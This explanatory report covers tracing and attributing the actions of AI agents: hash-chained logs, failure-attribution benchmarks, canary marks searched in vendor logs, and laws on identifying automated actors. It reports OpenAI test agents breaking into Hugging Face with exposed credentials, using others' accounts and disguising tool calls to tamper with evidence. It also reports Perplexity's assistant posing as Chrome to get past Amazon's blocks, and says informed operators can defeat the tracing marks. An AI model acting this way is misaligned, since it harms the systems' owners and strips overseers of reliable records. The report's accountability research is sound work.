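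*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes giving every agent its own chain of signed records. Each record would include the hash of that agent's previous record and identifiers for the agent, its owner, the request, the rule check and the decision. Hood argues that ordinary logs show that a request arrived and an action followed, but can't prove that the same agent was behind both or that the entry is the original. Investigators would treat any broken link as evidence of forgery or omission, which seems too strict because a crash could also lose a record. The document is an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

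None of these methods corrects a false entry. If the software logs "identity confirmed" because the sub-agent reported it, and the report was wrong, the hash chain will preserve the error. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether someone altered it before the signature.

### Measuring how much an investigator can recover

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well records identify who was responsible. Both cover the actions that matter to the organisation's policies, such as payments and file deletions:

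attribution completeness = actions with the whole chain recovered / all such actions

chain depth = total links recovered / all such actions

Completeness is the share of chains recovered in full, and average depth is the mean number of links recovered, counting backwards from the executor and stopping at the first gap. Suppose a shop examines 100 refunds, each with a true chain of billing agent, support agent and manager. It recovers all three links for 70 refunds and only the billing agent for the other 30. Completeness is 70 / 100, or 70%, and average depth is (70 × 3 + 30 × 1) / 100, or 2.4.

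Average depth can be fairly high even when completeness is very low. If the shop could always use its records to trace a refund as far as the support agent but never to the manager, average depth would be 2 out of 3 and completeness would be zero. Calculating either measure requires knowing the true chain, so in practice the shop would have to use test refunds it set up itself.

Nian and colleagues examined real systems for security flaws that would make records untrustworthy, but did not calculate these measures for those systems. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

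This is weak evidence about attribution, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still keep an excellent log of who sent it. The count may also include many false alarms. When the researchers used a later version of the same software to scan another project, OpenClaw, the software automatically classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected how OpenClaw treats its extensions by design.

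Their test of an enforcement point called Aegis is more informative. Aegis checked each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed, hash-chained record, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records captured the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of agents behind the request. For the disputed refund, they would identify the billing agent but might not show which agents were behind its request.

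The researchers also tried to identify agents without logs. Their software subtly adjusts each agent's choice of words so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method could show which agent wrote a misleading report, but not which agent made a payment, because a payment contains no prose to analyse.

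Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and examined only open-source projects. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### The agent that acted and the agent that caused it

A perfect record would show that the billing agent sent the £4,000. But the billing agent had a valid approval and followed its instructions, so replacing it would not prevent another theft.

The cause of an error may be a faulty instruction file rather than the agent that acted on it. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which a company's policy allows ordinary payment processing only for invoices under $25,000. An outdated instruction file gives the agent a limit of $50,000, so the agent sends a $45,000 invoice through the ordinary process instead of to the procurement department. Later steps proceed despite a warning that procurement has to review the invoice. The agent made the mistake,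 but any other agent reading that file might have done the same.

Finding the executor is a matter of looking it up, provided the record exists. Finding the cause requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the "decisive error" as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If F is the set of steps where a correction would have saved the task, the decisive step is

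t* = min F

and the responsible agent is whichever one acted at step t*.

To test whether language models can find these errors, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents trying to answer research questions using tools such as web browsers. In 126 of the failures, an algorithm had designed the group for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system whose logs had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

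The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. One method had it read the whole log at once, and another had it read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it noticed. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on identifying the step responsible for a failure. The method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then selects at most four candidates and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

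The table compares the methods when the model doesn't know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, hand-designed system | Step, hand-designed system | Agent, algorithm-designed groups | Step, algorithm-designed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| One step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
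| Tracing backwards (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is real progress, though the dataset is small enough to make the differences between recent methods look larger than they are. On the hand-designed system, Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best at finding the step by 3.45 percentage points, or about two logs out of 58. An earlier method was slightly better at finding the agent in the algorithm-designed groups, at 68.8%.

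Some of the dataset's labels are also questionable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the software running the agents had crashed in 26 of the 58 hand-designed runs. In 25 of those, a fallback in that software produced the final answer, yet the labels attribute the failure to the coordinating agent in four runs and to another agent, usually the web browser agent, in 21. An agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but if the crash was the cause, a method that correctly identified it would get no credit.

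### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

An investigator who finds the right step in a log has also found the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that one agent may act many times in a log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Magentic-One has five agents, and its longest log has 130 steps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy in identifying the step fell almost to zero for the longest logs.

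Mistakes also spread from one agent to the next. If the sub-agent reports a false identity check, the support agent repeats it, the manager relies on it and the billing agent pays. Each of those later steps looks wrong in hindsight. Other mistakes do no harm because an agent corrects them in time. The investigator has to separate the original error from its consequences and from these harmless mistakes.

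Incomplete logs make it much harder to identify which agent caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed because the logs record each agent's outputs but not its inputs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs and the system's design. An AI investigator that could search these records and was given the correct answer to the task identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%. Without the inputs and design information, it identified the agent in 54% and the step in 17%.

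Removing only the inputs reduced accuracy on the step to 19%, so the shop should record what each agent read as well as what it did. SARC's six fields don't include the inputs. Recording them means storing customers' messages and personal details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with privacy rules that limit data collection, and suggest redaction and restricted access without testing either.

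Rerunning the task with a suspected mistake corrected tests a cause more directly. When Chen and colleagues allowed this, accuracy on the step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The shop would also need a copy of its systems in which a rerun couldn't send another £4,000.

People find long logs difficult too. Three people independently labelled the critical step in each log of *TrajErrBench*, a set of 486 failures described in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). Their agreement was 0.91 on logs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding logs averaging 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

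Newer datasets handle this uncertainty in different ways. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Its creators kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which error caused each failure. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), MP-Bench allows for several steps being plausible causes of the same failure.

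All of these tests start with a task already known to have failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out about Who&When Pro. The shop knows something went wrong only because the customer complained, and no one would investigate a theft that went unnoticed.

An unreliable method can still help the shop with repairs if it is applied to many failures. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual cases, but all three correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. The shop could use that result to decide which agent to fix first, but not to settle a dispute over one refund.

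Some disagreements about the cause are really about responsibility. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error in the refund is the sub-agent's false report, because it came first. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it had the job of checking for such errors and failed to do it. Given the same log, they would blame the support agent if it was supposed to check the sub-agent's evidence. Better records can't settle which rule is right, so the shop has to decide in advance which agent is responsible for checking what.

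## Tracing an unknown agent from the outside

The shop's logs can show which of its own agents sent the £4,000, but they cover only the shop's own systems. The thief may have used an AI agent too, perhaps one that tried the same story on a hundred other shops that day. The shop has only the customer account that the thief took over, a network address and some chat messages. None of these identifies the person who runs the agent.

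### What the victim and the vendor can each see

If the thief's agent uses a model that a vendor hosts, both the shop and the vendor have records of what it did. The shop has the conversation and the refund, but it can't see which account with the vendor was used. The vendor has that account, along with the text that the agent sent to the model, the model's replies and the time. It doesn't see where the agent sends its messages or what happens as a result.

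*Who Owns This Agent?* accepts that investigators can already close this gap in a single case by combining network logs, payment records and legal orders. It objects that each case needs a separate investigation across several companies, and that agents may cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. The paper compares this with reports of software flaws, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025 and still fell further behind. The analogy isn't evidence about agents, but it shows how quickly case-by-case work can pile up.

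Human criminals leave the same gap in the evidence, but an agent's operator may not know about the harm, so even an honest one may not come forward.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents to test their hacking ability. As both vendor and operator, it had the agents' records from the start, but it still took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible.

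| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies connect their investigations |
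| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without identifying the attacker. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used an AI model on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline in hours, which it says would usually take days. It correctly concluded that autonomous agents had run the attack, and it thought they were built on software for security research, but it didn't know which model they used. It suggested either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an openly available model without restrictions. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards.

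The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

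*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement the next day that each company had discovered the activity on its own systems before they made contact.

The alert on 19 July was lucky, because it came from later activity inside OpenAI's systems that, according to the technical report, played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to search its records. The server name could in principle have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the connection came only after OpenAI called.

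Other clues pointed to the wrong people. The agents had used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so a log of account names would have implicated those users. They had also sent some traffic through a program that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its account of this outside infrastructure on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of a public security test, so the label was weak evidence of who owned the program.

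A wrong guess about the attacker could have had serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) says the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face's first notice did not rule out a Chinese origin.

### What the later reports could say about individual agents

Once OpenAI opened its records, investigators could be far more specific. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on a shared message board.

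The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face had seen that the actions came from many short-lived environments, but its notice did not give the number of agents. In late July, Fortune (2026) still described the attacker as a single agent.

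The records also showed that around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. METR couldn't rule out that other models accounted for a small share of the activity.

Some agents had recognisable roles. One that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. A successor with a similar name handed out roughly 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Names that agents choose for themselves are useful in a search, but someone has to work out what they refer to.

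To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the collection contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

There were three reasons for caution:

- The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had disguised as different commands. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. They saw no agent succeed in deleting its log, but couldn't exclude it.
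- The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. They checked their estimates against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- There was too much text for three people to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found errors in their work and expects that it missed others.

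Hugging Face needed much less than this. All 700 agents had the same operator, so Hugging Face only had to identify that operator to know whom to contact. The records of individual agents mattered more to OpenAI, which had to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

### How long the public waited

The break-in was not the only time OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts. The delay before the public learned of each case varied widely.

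| What the agents did | When | Public account | Delay from the last day of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days |
| Stored files and credentials in another person's account at an outside company | 9–13 July | 28 July | 15 days |
| Used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | 26 May | 26 August | 92 days |

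The first two dates come from OpenAI's announcement and its later update. The third is the date of its technical report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered the same day. OpenAI had already said on 28 July that its models had used a few accounts in other tests, but it did not give this detail. It has found no evidence that the activity in May was connected to the July break-in.

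In the fastest case, the victim noticed, kept a detailed log and published a notice within days, and the operator was willing to call the victim. A thief who runs an agent deliberately won't call the victim, so eight days is probably a poor guide to how long it would take to identify such a thief.

### Marking what the agent reads

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to connect the two sets of records. An investigator places content containing a mark, called a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes that content to its model, the canary appears in the vendor's log next to the account.

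Suppose the shop suspects that an agent is behind a series of refund requests in its support chat. It reports this to an organisation that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a police unit. The search would then work as follows:

1. The investigator writes a reply in the chat that contains an invented reference number, "RT-58KD-2206".
2. The agent reads the reply at 14:03 and sends it to its model to decide what to say next.
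3. The investigator asks each participating vendor to search for that number between 14:01 and 14:05. The window allows for queues and for clocks that disagree slightly.
4. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in those four minutes and finds the matching account.

The vendor could then warn the operator, suspend the account or keep the evidence for a court. The investigator doesn't read other customers' sessions, and honest operators don't have to register their agents in advance. The short window also keeps the work manageable, because the vendor searches only a few minutes of its log.

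The investigator can't always start a conversation with the agent. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the investigator has to predict where it will go next. An agent working through a company's staff list will probably reach the next name soon, so the investigator could put a mark in that person's reply. One that picks its targets less predictably is harder to intercept. If the investigator guesses wrong, the agent never reads the mark and the search finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

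### Exact strings

A random string is enough to trace an agent if its operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, a text search recovered every exact string that reached the model, including reference codes in conversations and random identifiers in web servers' replies.

Some strings never reach the model, even when no one has tried to remove them. An agent on the telephone may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it on. The researchers ran marked web pages through common text-extraction tools. Most tools kept almost all the visible marks the researchers report. When a language model did the extraction, each of those marks still got through more than 60% of the time. Hidden parts of a page are more likely to disappear, so an investigator should put the string in text or a filename that the agent needs.

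The search itself takes little computation. In a test with up to 13,000 documents, search time rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors already store, was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large vendor might have far more than 13,000 sessions in a busy few minutes, but it could divide the search among many machines.

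### Marks carried by meaning

For cases where exact strings would be lost, the researchers developed marks that depend on meaning or style, which can survive a summary or translation. The mark might be the writer's mood or a habit of phrasing in a conversation, or the purpose or layout of a web page.

One such property identifies almost nothing, because many customers are angry at any given moment. The method therefore uses a combination. The investigator starts with a list of possible properties, secretly picks a few at random and works them into the content. If K is the secret set and P is the set of properties that the vendor's software detects in a session, the session counts as a match when

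|P ∩ K| ≥ m

where m is the number of marks required. In the conversation tests the list had 30 properties, so there were 142,506 possible sets of five. The vendor needs to know which five to look for, but the agent's operator doesn't know them.

To build the list, the researchers have a language model suggest properties that suit the setting. They then check how often each one occurs in 500 ordinary examples and drop the very rare ones, which would stand out, and the very common ones, which would provide little evidence.

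The researchers tested three settings with five marks each. The recovery rate is the share of marked sessions the search found, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions it wrongly flagged.

| Setting | Marks required | Recovery rate | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber (agents solving hacking exercises) | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

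The recovery rates are high, but at a false-match rate of 10.6%, about one in ten unrelated web sessions would also match, which matters when a vendor searches many sessions at once. Requiring all five marks on web pages lowers the false-match rate to 2.0%, but recovery falls to 86.3%. Adding marks can also help, as a search with nine marks and four required recovered 99.4% of marked conversations.

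False matches happen because ordinary sessions have these properties too. In the hacking exercises, unmarked sessions triggered the detectors for an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties. Some sessions will contain four of the five secret properties by chance.

When an informed operator resists, recovery falls, to 19.2% in the worst setting.

### How far to trust the rates

The tests were less realistic than some of the sample sizes suggest. A language model generated the 200,000 conversations, about 180,000 of which the researchers used to measure false matches, and real customers may write quite differently. Each conversation had only six human messages, and the researchers rewrote one message for each mark, so five marks needed a fairly long exchange. A shop may not be able to keep a thief's agent talking that long.

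The web tests used real pages and measured the false-match rate on about 200,000 of them. The hacking tests used a small, openly available model on 15 exercises the researchers wrote. They measured false matches on only 150 sessions, so one extra false match would change that rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

The marked examples in the web and hacking tests were also longer than the unmarked ones. The detector has more chances to find any property in a longer text, whether or not someone planted it. The researchers didn't compare texts of equal length, so some of the gap between the recovery and false-match rates may come from length.

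No vendor searched its real customer logs in these tests. The method assumes that the vendor keeps such logs, connects each session to an account and answers requests honestly. It also covers only hosted models, because a thief who runs an openly available model on a private computer leaves no record with any vendor, whether or not a mark is used.

Even a correct match may lead to the wrong person. If a stranger planted an instruction that misled an honest company's agent, the search would find the company. That is still useful, because the company can stop its agent and look for the instruction. But the vendor shouldn't treat the account holder as the culprit without further evidence. The researchers want a review before a vendor acts on a match, and a record of every request so that no one can use the system to spy on customers.

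### Whether marks would have helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face might not have needed to plant anything to use this method. Any long enough string that the agent read can serve as a mark if it is unique within the search window. Hugging Face's log covered thousands of actions, and its files and credentials contained many such strings. It could have sent one to the main vendors on 16 July and asked who had a matching session. The companies eventually did something similar by hand, when the same credentials, server name and storage account turned up in both investigations.

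A formal request might have saved several days, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. Hugging Face would also have had to ask OpenAI without knowing whether the attacker used a hosted model at all, and someone would have had to set up a system for such requests beforehand, with rules about who may ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

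### Why recognising the model is not enough

Researchers have also tried to identify a model from what it writes or does. In fingerprinting, they ask it chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. In watermarking, the vendor's software slightly changes the model's choice of words to create a pattern that a detector can later find.

*Who Owns This Agent?* argues that neither method can find the operator. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and a fingerprint doesn't distinguish between them. If a million accounts used the model behind the shop's suspicious messages, even a test that always identified the model correctly would leave the shop with a million suspects. Only the vendor's records connect a session to an account, and to search them the vendor needs something that appears in that session and few others.

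A vendor could in principle give every account its own watermark pattern, much as Nian and colleagues did for the agents in small groups, though telling a million accounts apart would be far harder. The researchers therefore overstate slightly when they say that watermarks can show at most which model wrote a text.

An agent's behaviour has similar limits as evidence of who owns it. Hugging Face recognised the general type of software behind the attack from its actions, but this didn't reveal the owner. Recognising GPT-5.6 Sol would have made every customer with access to it a suspect. Recognising the internal research model would have pointed to OpenAI, since only a small number of its staff used it, but outsiders had no known examples of that model's behaviour to compare with the attack. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*,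 OpenAI supplied the information that Hugging Face couldn't.

Recognizing the model can still narrow a search. If the shop's investigator can tell that the thief's agent uses a model that only one vendor hosts, the investigator can start by asking that vendor to search its logs. If the model is openly available, recognizing it may not show the investigator which company to ask, because many companies host the same weights and anyone with a suitable computer can run them privately.

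## Laws that require automated actors to be identified

Tracing an unknown agent depends on records that its operator or vendor may not have kept or may not want to share. A law can require companies to keep these records or agents to identify themselves. Financial regulators in Europe have long required records of which algorithm made a trade. In the United States, courts are still deciding whether a shopping agent must identify itself to a website.

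### Algorithm codes in finance

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its accompanying regulation require investment firms to report their trades to a regulator and identify the person or algorithm responsible. The report has separate fields for the investment decision, such as buying 1,000 shares in a carmaker, and the execution decision, such as sending the order to a particular exchange. If a trader picks the shares and an algorithm picks the exchange, the firm enters the trader's national ID number in the first field and the algorithm's code in the second.

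The technical standard for these reports, *RTS 22 May 2016* (2016), explains that execution has its own field because whoever sets the conditions of an order can also be responsible for market abuse. The two fields resemble the planner and executor in SARC's records.

The firm, rather than the regulator, assigns the algorithm codes. Each code must identify one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reuse it for another. In the UK version of the rules, the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* allows codes of up to 50 characters. Firms leave the investment field blank if no person or algorithm inside the firm made the decision, for example because a client did.

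When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, the firm has to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. The shop needs a similar rule for its agents.

Exchanges keep similar records. Equiduct (2025), a European exchange, instructs the firms that trade on it to identify the client, the investment decision maker and whoever handled execution for every order. The order itself contains only short codes, and each firm separately uploads a file that links those codes to the full identifiers, so an order doesn't have to include a trader's national ID number.

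The instructions also cover corrections, including a daily file of outstanding corrections, so Equiduct evidently expects some links to be missing or wrong. Some errors would be hard for an exchange to detect. For example, if a firm gave two algorithms the same code, every report would look complete, and someone would have to inspect the firm to find the mistake.

Having an outside authority assign the identifiers doesn't prevent errors either, as the wrong aircraft addresses in Europe showed.

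Unlike the shop, financial regulators know the operator from the start because they license the firms, so the codes only have to tell one firm's algorithms apart. The codes would not identify a stranger's agent in the shop's support chat. They also suit conventional programs better than AI agents. If a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the agent may behave differently even though the firm's own code hasn't changed, and the firm might not think to assign a new identifier.

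### Rules that reach AI agents

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that they log events automatically and people can oversee and stop them. Companies that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties have been deferred and are not yet in effect. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. The logs would also stay with the companies involved, so a website could not use them to identify a visitor as an agent.

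Other governments have so far relied more on guidance. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI asks organisations to limit what their agents can reach and to decide where a person must approve an action, but it is voluntary, as are NIST's tenets. China has built a national identity system for agents. He, Shan and colleagues, who helped to build it, write in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) that no law currently requires anyone to register an agent with it. They add that the pressure to register will grow if more services refuse unregistered agents.

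### Amazon against Perplexity

Where no general rule requires AI agents to identify themselves, a website can set its own. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay within the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent could identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to each website it visits.

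The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability* reports that, according to Amazon, the assistant was logging in to customers' accounts by August 2025 while presenting itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon tried to block it, and Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet and to identify its agents. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

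Amazon argues that an app that buys things from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity compares its assistant to an employee hired by the customer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes Perplexity's claim that such an agent has "exactly the same permissions you have". Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

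Perplexity's comparison leaves out the website's permission. A customer can let an assistant use her account, but she can't give permission on Amazon's behalf, just as a user can't authorise something that an agent's operator prohibits. Amazon's position has a weakness too. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the user-agent string Perplexity refused to use would have let Amazon block the assistant as well as identify it. If websites routinely block agents that identify themselves, developers will have a strong reason to build agents that don't.

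### What the courts have decided

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, accessed password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the site. It also required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

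On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to Ropes & Gray, the decision depended heavily on how Perplexity had built the product. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The user's own browser then makes the request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

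The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as a person and treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced. They therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the conclusion legally and technically correct.

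The court decided only that this law was probably the wrong one for Amazon's complaint, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It gave agents no general right to hide what they are, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. The result might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its vendor's servers.

The ruling attributes the access to the user, at least for this law and this design, even though a model chose each click. If a customer's assistant did the same on the shop's website, the shop could not easily accuse the assistant's developer of hacking.

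Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's hacking theory, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but Amazon presumably doesn't want to sue them.

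In November Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended case. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The version may matter because the August ruling depended on how the product worked. No court has yet made a final decision on whether the assistant must identify itself.

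Amazon hasn't waited for a law that requires AI agents to identify themselves. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use what people share without seeing their passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without such identification, so websites have some defence against undeclared agents. But Perplexity got around an earlier block with a software update, and Meta could try the same.

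### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Amazon and Perplexity are arguing about whether a website may know that its visitor is an agent. Flanagan is more concerned about what websites could learn about the person using it. She gives the example of a traveler who tells an agent to find a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A record of her visits to airline websites would show that she wanted to travel, but the agent's instructions would also reveal her health, her budget and her plan to change jobs.

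The danger grows if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere. An airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site might each know only a little about the agent's user, but they could combine their records into a profile, much as advertisers already do by tracking people across websites.

Flanagan argues that a service should first decide what it needs to know, not that agents should be anonymous. For example, an airline may need proof that an agent has authority to spend £300, but that proof doesn't require the name of the person who authorised the spending. The information that services exchange to trust an agent could still identify its user.

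A shop that wants its money back from a thief eventually needs the thief's name, or at least a court that can get it. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against showing names to every service in advance than against keeping a way to find a name after a crime.

### Splitting the name from the agent

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe is designed to let an agent prove that it has a verified owner without revealing who the owner is. The link between agent and owner is split between two government bodies, an arrangement that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national online identity service, knows only the person, while the State Information Center, a public institution attached to the national planning agency, knows only the agent.

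A person registers an agent as follows:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks who she is, including a scan of her face. She does this only once, however many agents she registers.
2. The ministry confirms to the center that she is a real person, and sends a reference number in place of her name. The number is always the same for her dealings with the center, but any other organisation would receive a different one.
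3. The center gives her a digital identifier without learning her name.
4. She installs the center's connecting software alongside her agent. The agent has a pair of keys, and she registers the public one with the center. The private key stays with the agent.
5. The center issues a signed credential that ties her digital identifier to the agent's public key. China's internet registry gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

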